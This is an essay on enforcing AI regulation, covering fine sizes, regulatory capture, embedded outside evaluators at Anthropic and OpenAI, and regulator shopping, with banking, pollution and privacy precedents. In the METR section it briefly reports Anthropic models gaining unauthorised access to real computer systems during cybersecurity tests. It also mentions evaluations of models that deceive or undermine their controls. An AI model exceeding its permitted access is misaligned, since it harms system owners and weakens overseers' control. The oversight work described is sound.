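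The model also assumes that the company planned the misconduct. If a few employees broke the law against the company's interests, a discount might persuade its leaders to report the violation instead of hiding it. Chemical companies also couldn't have planned their earlier conduct around the EPA's 1991 amnesty unless they saw it coming, whereas companies can plan around a permanent discount.

Compulsory reporting avoids much of this problem. In a related version of the model, companies can adopt a compliance programme that raises the chance of detection from 40% to 60%. Harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7 if the government rewards them with a 40% discount, but falls to 5.1 if it requires the programme and offers no discount. The AI laws in the EU, California and New York already require developers to report serious incidents, so regulators there shouldn't need to offer large discounts for the same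 information, though they do need a penalty for not reporting that is large enough to make developers report.

### What the maximum fines mean to an AI developer

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At about $185 million a day, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine per violation, every eight minutes.

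The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, is much larger. But the previous year's turnover can understate the current size of a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Four times that, $5.6 billion, is a rough estimate for the whole year, and 3% of it is about $170 million. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, annual revenue would be $68 billion, and 3% would be about $2 billion.

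The figure for 2026 will be much higher. The growth rates in the filing imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the total will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine will be about $1.5 billion.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time for Anthropic to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
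| New York, later violations (from 2027) | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, based on 2025 turnover | About $170 million | 22 hours |
| EU, based on 2026 turnover | About $1.5 billion | 8 days |

In EU competition law, the maximum fine depends on turnover in the year before the decision. If courts read the AI Act the same way, the maximum fine would rise about ninefold between a decision in December 2026 and one in January 2027. A fast-growing developer would then increase its maximum fine by dragging out the case, which would partly offset the usual advantage of delay.

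Whether these amounts would deter a violation depends on what the developer gains from it. Suppose a developer skips a month of safety tests to release a model early, and the model adds 10% to its revenue. For a company of Anthropic's size, releasing a month early would bring in about $570 million in extra revenue, or $285 million in profit if half of that is profit. A $1 million penalty would make almost no difference. A $1.5 billion fine would be enough to deter the developer if it thought it had at least a 19% chance of paying it. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though, and a smaller fine would have to be more likely to have the same effect.

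An AI developer may be less able to pay a fine than its revenue suggests. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and a $1.5 billion fine would have more than tripled that loss. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so it needs to keep its customers and investors.

A developer in that position may fear losing a market more than paying a fine. If a company of Anthropic's size earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it about $13.6 billion, nine times the maximum fine.

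But a threat of exclusion has to be believable. The US government can exclude a drug maker from Medicare and Medicaid, its largest health insurance programmes. *Twenty-Seven Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties* (Almashat, Lang and colleagues, 2018) reports no known case of a parent company being excluded for illegal activity, despite 412 federal and state settlements since 1991. A drug company's lawyers could reasonably advise that it would never be excluded.

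### Harms larger than the company

No fine can take more than a company has. If an AI system caused damage greater than its developer's assets, the developer would go bankrupt and the victims would bear the rest. Its shareholders would lose their investment but wouldn't normally owe anything more. A company that considers only its own losses therefore compares the cost of a precaution with

Expected payment = p × the smaller of (harm, assets)

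where p is the probability that the harm occurs and the company has to pay for it.

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and removes a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so the safeguard is worth having. But a developer with $500 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year, and it saves money by going without the safeguard. The threat of a $1 trillion fine wouldn't change this.

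Bankruptcy can protect shareholders from part of the cost of a company's misconduct. The California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over a 2018 wildfire and paid a fine of about $3.4 million, the legal maximum. Admati and colleagues report that it also used bankruptcy to reduce what it owed to victims, while its shareholders kept part of the company's value.

Compulsory insurance would help a little by making more money available to victims and making the developer pay for the risk every year instead of only after a disaster. In the example, a policy covering another $500 billion would cost at least $50 million a year. If the insurer waived this premium for developers with the safeguard, the developer's total incentive to install it would be $100 million a year, still only half the cost. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and a $10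 trillion loss could bankrupt them too.

Admati and colleagues mention that a government could also collect a large fine by making the company issue new shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion owes $10 billion. It could give the government enough new shares to own 10% of the company. The existing shareholders would lose $10 billion, but the company would keep its cash, staff and customers. This might suit AI developers, whose shares can be worth a great deal even while the companies are losing money. Regulators could impose larger fines without bankrupting the company, but they still could not collect more than the company is worth.

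For the largest harms, penalising the missing safeguard makes more sense than waiting for the catastrophe. If a regulator were certain to notice that the $200 million safeguard was missing, an annual fine slightly above $200 million would be enough to deter the omission. If the regulator had a 50% chance of noticing, the fine would have to exceed $400 million. The developer in the example could pay either amount. But before a catastrophe there are no victims to complain or sue, so the penalty works only if someone with access to the developer's systems checks for the safeguard and is willing to report that it is missing.

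## Regulators and auditors who depend on the firms they oversee

An inspector who finds a missing safeguard may have reasons not to report it. The firm may pay the inspector's fee, control access to the evidence or be a likely future employer, and any of these can distort a report even without a bribe. A good experiment with pollution auditors shows how to reduce the problem. The evidence on government examiners who work inside banks is less clear, but AI developers have mostly borrowed from that model.

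### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually end up with the regulation they want. A favourable rule is worth a lot to a few firms, while its costs are spread across many people who barely notice them. In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the 1930s, which protected railways from competition. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where rail journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat to railways.

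Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the same reasoning to technology and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather rely on general law, such as the law of fraud and liability for harm. That would leave the industry fewer rules to influence, but general law took decades to help DuPont's victims.

Daniel Carpenter, a co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, and David Moss proposed a test for regulatory capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). It is stricter than treating every decision that suits an industry as capture, which Stigler's theory can tempt people to do. Anyone alleging capture must first say what policy would serve the public interest, in enough detail for others to dispute it. They must then show that actual policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they need evidence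 that the industry deliberately pushed for the change and plausibly caused a good part of it.

The acceptable level of PFOA in West Virginia comes close to meeting this test. DuPont's own guideline is a reasonable benchmark, and a team that DuPont helped appoint set a far looser limit. DuPont's hiring of former regulators is weaker evidence, because nobody has linked it to a particular decision.

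Several other problems look like capture from the outside.

| Cause | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few staff | Inspectors did not visit 1,328 large generators of hazardous waste in five years | More inspectors |
| Too little expertise | SEC examiners did not understand how Madoff's trades were supposed to work | Specialists and routine checks with third parties |
| A government's choice | The Justice Department dropped its suit against Denka after an election | Voting, or laws that let other people sue |
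| Capture | The acceptable level of PFOA rose from 1 to 150 parts per billion | Funding and evidence that the industry does not control |

These causes can overlap. If an industry persuades a legislature to cut an agency's budget, capture caused the resulting shortage of inspectors. But a government that promised voters less enforcement isn't captured just because companies are pleased with it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has reduced regulation's benefits but not eliminated them. Most of the cases in this history look like weak capture, so the sensible response is usually to repair the regulator rather than abolish it.

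### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires plants that could pollute heavily to get an outside audit every year. Until the reforms described here, each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, and the auditor sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

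Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 kept the old rules. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer shop around.
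- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Technicians went back to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Carelessness can't easily explain this, because it would have produced errors in both directions.

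Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their skill or character.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. This is the most important result for the gap between detecting misconduct and stopping it, because it shows that honest detection changed what the plants did.

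The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Copying only the central pool, for example, would be risky, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no back-checks might do less work.

The auditors' reports also went to a regulator that could close a plant. A second experiment in Gujarat by the same team, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), shows why that power matters. The researchers doubled the rate of inspections at some plants by adding visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspections mostly found violations too small for the regulator to punish. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it was better at finding the extreme polluters, which did face costly penalties.

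### Examiners inside the banks

Government examiners work in the offices of the largest US banks, often for years, and see the same bankers every day. They can demand records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices, so they have the legal power that Gujarat's auditors lacked.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out what its bank supervisors had missed. Beim's confidential 2009 report described excessive deference to banks and a workplace where people were afraid to speak up. Staff sought consensus, which tended to soften findings. One employee told Beim about colleagues who managed relations with a bank: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts and encouraging them to disagree.

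The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance for large banks. Her superiors disagreed, and one of them pointed to a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. She said it was because she had refused to change her finding.

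Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in 2014. In one recording, a senior supervisor described a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The examiners questioned Goldman about the deal but did not stop it.

The New York Fed "categorically" rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014, ruling that the whistleblower statute did not protect her because the guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring was not a law or regulation. The judge did not decide whether the Fed had been too lenient.

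The recordings don't meet Carpenter and Moss's test. There is no public evidence that Goldman asked the Fed to overrule Segarra, and her superiors may honestly have thought she was wrong. But deference can do the same damage even when the industry doesn't push for it. James Kwak, in a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, calls this cultural capture, in which regulators gradually adopt the views of people they like, respect or identify with. It is probably a bigger danger for resident examiners than bribery or lobbying, and it is harder to prove.

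Examiners who work inside a bank can still miss risks in some of its units. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on trades in its Chief Investment Office. The New York Times reported that year that about 40 examiners from the New York Fed and 70 from another federal agency worked at the bank, but none worked in that unit. The Fed's inspector general later found that New York Fed staff had recognised risks there years earlier and planned an examination that never took place, partly because of limited resources.

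Even so, close supervision seems to help. Supervisors focus most on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so banks of the same size can get different amounts of attention in different districts. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses this difference to show that banks that got more attention took less risk and were no less profitable. So the Beim report is better evidence for changing how examiners work than for removing them.

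### Officials who later join the industry

Some studies find that officials who later move to industry have stronger enforcement records, the opposite of what we would expect if officials went easy on firms that might hire them. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 cases of alleged accounting fraud. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally enforced the law more aggressively, for instance by recovering a larger share of investors' losses. For lawyers based in Washington, however, some results linked these moves to weaker enforcement.

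If a tough record helps lawyers get those jobs, banning such moves could make the agency's work worse and recruitment harder.

Officials and credit-rating analysts seem to be more lenient towards firms that later hire them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later employed them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit-rating analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers.

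These results are compatible because an SEC lawyer with dozens of possible employers gains from a general reputation for skill, while a patent examiner who hopes to work for one company gains by pleasing it. AI evaluators seem to be in a position more like the patent examiner's, since only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's, and cited bank supervision as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive this access. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors.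 Evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether information belongs in one of them.

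OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors with narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular type.

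The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this resembles contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards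 for this work exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

The rule on conversations matters because employees helped bring earlier cases to light. At 3M, one employee's report helped end the company's production of PFOA. Someone at OpenAI with similar concerns might hesitate to raise them with an assessor who has to tell the company that they made contact.

Apollo Research can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

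| Overseer | Who pays | Who may publish | Who may redact | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's auditors under the new system | A central pool | The regulator receives the results | Not the plant | The regulator |
| Resident bank examiners | Public agencies, some funded by fees on banks | The agency, which keeps most findings confidential | The agency | The agency |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's funders; Anthropic provides free use of its models | METR | Anthropic, within agreed categories | Only Anthropic |
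| OpenAI's assessors | No settled system; OpenAI provides Apollo Research with computing power | The assessors, within an agreed scope | OpenAI, for confidential information | Only OpenAI |

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners therefore holds for METR's access but not for its authority. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and it can't refuse an order without facing penalties. METR is in a better position in one respect, because bank examiners rarely publish anything. The public learned about the culture at the New York Fed only years later.

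### What METR found, and what it could do about it

METR's most critical recent findings came from a review it began before it had employee-like access. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' or users' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

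They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

If a bank examiner reached a similar conclusion about a bank's risk controls, the examiner's agency could order the bank to improve them by a certain date, but METR could only publish its conclusion. METR's reason for thinking the risk is low could also stop being true as models become more capable, and METR has no power to make Anthropic wait for better evidence before releasing its next model.

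Publication can still have an effect. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk from AI that automates research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can also expose problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. While collecting records to share with METR that August, staff found another incident in a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

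METR had deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate.

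Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state that redactions had occurred and which conclusions depended on them, but readers can't check those conclusions. By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, though it had the right to veto it. Evaluators with more access see more trade secrets, so a company has more to redact and the public has to trust the evaluator more.

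In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Anthropic decides whether a threshold has been crossed, which matters a great deal when its evaluator disagrees.

### How independent METR is

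*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

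METR has some financial independence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it used Anthropic's models for free. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its published criticism also suggests that it does not simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear.

METR depends on Anthropic for access, and would lose much of the information that makes its work valuable if Anthropic ended the arrangement. This gives METR a reason to be careful about the tone, scope and timing of its reports, even if everything in them is true. Outsiders can't tell whether this incentive has affected the reports, so structural protections are worth having even for evaluators who seem honest.

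Accenture, Anthropic's other large partner, is a consulting company that helps businesses adopt AI. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to sell Claude to those businesses. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's business, but it would profit from customers believing that Claude is safe.

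### What a Gujarat system for AI would need

A central fund is probably the easiest part to copy. A public body could collect a levy from every large developer and pay evaluators itself. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a levy of 0.1% would raise $68 million a year from that company alone, nearly as much as all the commitments METR announced in August.

Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would be harder. Few organisations can assess the most advanced models, and those few specialise, whereas any of Gujarat's many auditors could measure a given chimney. Developers would also object to giving an unfamiliar evaluator access to their trade secrets. A public body could at least choose the evaluator from an approved list, so that a developer could not replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

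In a back-check, a second team would repeat a sample of the first team's tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. Both problems would make back-checks harder. Standard methods would make it easier to tell honest mistakes from dishonest reports.

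The EU already has some of the necessary powers, since the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. METR says it provides technical assistance to the AI Office. But if the Commission wanted METR to evaluate Anthropic, the access agreement between the two might disqualify METR under the rule on recent contracts, even though it gave METR useful experience.

Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A company that helps design its own supervision may have useful knowledge, but it also has an interest in the result.

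### Lobbying and staff moves

Lobbying by AI companies is much easier to document than its effect on the law. In 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken the draft AI Act. The company had argued to officials that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, and the final law did not treat it that way. OpenAI got the result it wanted on this point, but that does not show that its lobbying caused the result. Lawmakers also added separate duties for general-purpose models, so the law did not move only in OpenAI's direction.

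New York's RAISE Act is a stronger candidate for regulatory capture when judged against its original version, which banned the release of unreasonably risky models. Later amendments removed that ban. Parts of the industry opposed the act, and a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced a campaign against its sponsor, Alex Bores, before the governor signed it.

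The reason for the governor's decision has not been established. The governor was also under pressure from a president who opposed state AI laws, and may have wanted to match California's approach for its own sake. Drafts, meeting records and the origin of the replacement text would help settle the question.

Companies sometimes lobby for rules as well as against them. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed. SB 53 spares smaller developers its main duties, so a wish to burden smaller competitors, which Stigler might suspect, doesn't explain Anthropic's position very well.

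Anthropic also gave Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but defended its overall record. A company can sincerely want some regulation and still try to shape it in its own favour.

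People also move between AI companies and the organisations that advise on how to govern them. The Carnegie report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues lists eighteen writers and advisers. Since completing their work on it, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI. Cuéllar had helped lead the expert report that first set out the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53. Another writer, Michael Chen, now works at the California office that receives reports of AI incidents. A fourth, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors.

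The moves show that the companies, the evaluators and the government draw their expertise from the same small group of people, but they aren't evidence that anyone softened a recommendation in the hope of a job. Moves like Chen's may even shorten the gap between detecting misconduct and stopping it, because an official who understands the technology is less likely to misread a warning the way SEC staff misread warnings about Madoff.

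The studies of patent examiners and credit-rating analysts suggest a better test than counting job changes. Researchers could compare how officials treated their future employer, before moving there, with how they treated its competitors. This isn't yet possible for AI regulators, who have decided almost no cases. Researchers could run the test once there are enough cases if agencies recorded who worked on each decision and where those people went next.

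## Firms that choose their regulator

A firm that can't win over its regulator may be able to switch to another. Jurisdiction shopping means choosing a location, legal form or licence to come under a more lenient authority. A US bank, for example, can operate under a federal or a state charter, and the charter determines who examines it.

A firm gains from shopping for a lenient regulator only if moving costs less than complying with the rules it already faces. Other jurisdictions also have to recognise the new regulator's decisions, because a licence from a lenient regulator is worth little if the firm can't use it where its customers are. Finally, the regulator has to gain from attracting firms, through fees, taxes or jobs, or it will have little reason to stay lenient once the harm becomes obvious.

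Firms also move for lower taxes, cheaper land or better staff, and such a move isn't jurisdiction shopping even if the new regulator turns out to be lenient. A reasonable test is whether the firm would have moved if both regulators had been equally strict. Lobbying is also different, because firms that lobby are trying to change the rules for everyone rather than choosing among existing ones.

### Two examiners at the same bank

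Differences between regulators are hard to measure because weak banks may seek out lenient ones. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by studying US banks that could not choose who examined them. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

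The table shows who was responsible for the rating changes between 1996 and 2010.

| Rating change | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The same bank therefore tended to get a worse rating when federal examiners took their turn than when state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital during the federal turns, so the stricter examiners seem to have changed banks' behavior as well as their ratings.

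The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. A bank whose past ratings had a gap one standard deviation wider was 40% more likely to later become a "problem bank", meaning one rated 4 or 5. Agarwal and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove leniency caused the trouble, since lenient regulators weren't assigned to states at random. They also note that a banking system with no problem banks would probably be taking too little risk.

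State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap by about half. States that spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners were also more lenient. The study found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job, and examiners in lenient states were less likely to move into finance. An earlier draft, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012), listed regulatory capture among the explanations.

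A regulator can therefore be too lenient for honest reasons. Local people lose jobs and loans when a bank is closed in a recession, and a state official has good reason to care about that. But a weak bank also most needs early correction during a recession.

The study shows how much leniency was available to banks, but not how many chose a regulator for that reason. States with more lenient regulators gained more new and relocating banks, though the banks may have had other reasons to go there.

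### Countrywide picks the Office of Thrift Supervision

Better evidence of motive comes from Countrywide Financial, one of the largest US mortgage lenders before the 2008 financial crisis. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversaw its bank, and the Federal Reserve oversaw the parent company. In December 2006, Countrywide applied to turn the bank into a thrift, a type of savings bank, which would put both the bank and its parent under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OTS approved the change in March 2007, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OTS Approves Countrywide's Thrift Charter Bid* (2007).

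Countrywide said publicly that it wanted a single regulator that specialised in housing. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found other reasons in the company's documents. An internal briefing paper described the OTS as less "intrusive" than the Federal Reserve and noted that it rarely carried out extensive on-site examinations of parent companies. Angelo Mozilo, the chief executive, told colleagues that the Federal Reserve seemed troubled by "pay option" mortgages while the OTS was not. These loans, a major source of Countrywide's profits, let borrowers pay less than the interest, so their debt could grow.

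The OTS also stood to gain. UPI (2008) reported that the agency was funded by fees from the firms it regulated and competed with other agencies for the largest ones. It had promoted the benefits of its supervision to Countrywide through an "outreach effort". A federal thrift charter was valid nationwide, so Countrywide could change regulators and keep its customers.

Countrywide's switch to the OTS is a clear case of jurisdiction shopping, but it probably caused little of the damage. Countrywide had already made many of its riskiest loans under its old regulators, and the market for subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) froze a few months after the switch. Countrywide's chief risk officer also thought the OTS was more familiar with these loans, so expertise may have been one reason for the switch.

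Washington Mutual, the largest firm the OTS oversaw, shows more clearly the harm such a regulator could do. According to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), the bank's fees paid for 12–15% of the agency's budget. The OTS's director, John Reich, called Washington Mutual's chief executive "my largest constituent" in an email. OTS examiners criticised the bank's lending standards every year from 2004, but the agency took no enforcement action until 2008, the year the bank failed.

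Levin was making a case against the OTS, and fees were only one possible explanation for the four-year delay. The agency's lead examiner at the bank wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" because the loans had not yet caused serious losses. But the OTS also guarded its jurisdiction. For months it refused to provide a desk at Washington Mutual for an examiner from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered the OCC to absorb the OTS, according to HousingWire.

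### The case for competing regulators

Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan defended this system to Congress in 1994, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. He said the possibility of losing banks to another agency kept regulators from becoming arbitrary or too rigid. A firm with only one possible regulator has to live with that regulator's mistakes. Supporters also argue that competition removes unnecessary rules and limits political interference, and that state examiners know their local banks better.

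The alternating examinations are a partial test. Before they began, state-chartered banks faced both sets of examiners in each cycle, and afterwards only one. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones whose supervision had not changed. The state-chartered banks' expenses fell and their profits rose slightly, so some of the earlier supervision was unnecessary. But their ratings improved while they held slightly less capital, which looks more like weaker supervision than safer banking.

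The regulators in this experiment shared the work instead of competing for clients, so it can't settle the argument. But banks' lending grew no more slowly during the stricter federal turns than during the state ones, which suggests that strictness did less harm than its critics feared.

Competition can also restrain a strict regulator even when no firm leaves it. Susan Bies, a Federal Reserve governor at the time, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that colleagues worried that tightening mortgage rules would put the banks they oversaw at a disadvantage. The OTS's opposition helped delay joint guidance on risky mortgages by almost a year.

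Greenspan's argument works best when the people who choose the regulator also bear the consequences of a bad choice. That wasn't true of Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets when it was close to failing, while the FDIC's insurance fund held about $45 billion to protect depositors at every insured bank in the country. If AI developers chose weak oversight, the harm would likewise fall partly on many people who had no part in the choice.

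### Ireland and Europe's lead-authority rule

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives many companies a lead authority. This is the regulator in the country of the company's main European establishment, usually its EU headquarters. The lead authority investigates cross-border cases and drafts a decision. Regulators in other affected countries then have four weeks to object, and if they can't agree, a board of all the national regulators settles the dispute.

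Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission leads many of the largest cases. Critics say it is slow and lenient. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved, a figure the Commission disputed.

The other regulators have wanted tougher decisions. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp €30–50 million for telling users too little about how it used their data. After the board intervened, the fine was €225 million. In 2022 Ireland proposed no fine for Facebook's transfers of European users' data to the US, but the board's decision led to a €1.2 billion fine the following year.

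These cases also show that the board can correct a lenient draft only after the lead authority has produced one. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, first complained about Facebook's data transfers in 2013, ten years before the fine. The delay wasn't all Ireland's fault, since the EU's highest court had to rule twice on the law governing those transfers. An urgent procedure lets other regulators act in their own countries for up to three months. From April 2027, a newer EU regulation will generally give lead authorities 15 months to produce a draft, with up to 12 more for complex cases.

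Google and Facebook set up their European headquarters in Ireland in the 2000s, long before the GDPR, so they probably didn't choose it for its privacy regulator. Low corporate tax was an obvious attraction, and Ireland also had an educated, English-speaking workforce. The arrangement still creates one of the dangers of jurisdiction shopping, because a country that depends on a few large companies for jobs and tax revenue decides how quickly to investigate them.

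OpenAI is a more recent example. It had no European establishment in March 2023, so Italy's regulator could act alone, and it temporarily blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. In February 2024 an Irish subsidiary became responsible for European users' data, which gave OpenAI a lead authority in Dublin. The company had ordinary business reasons to open an office there, and there is no public evidence that it sought leniency. But the change would make it harder for another country to act as quickly as Italy did.

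The AI Act mostly avoids this problem. The European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer can't get a more lenient regulator by moving its headquarters to another member state. For AI systems under national supervision, Article 79 lets a country restrict a dangerous system in its own market and notify the others. If nobody objects in time, the other countries have to take similar measures. A strict authority can therefore act first, whereas under the GDPR the other authorities have to wait for the lead authority.

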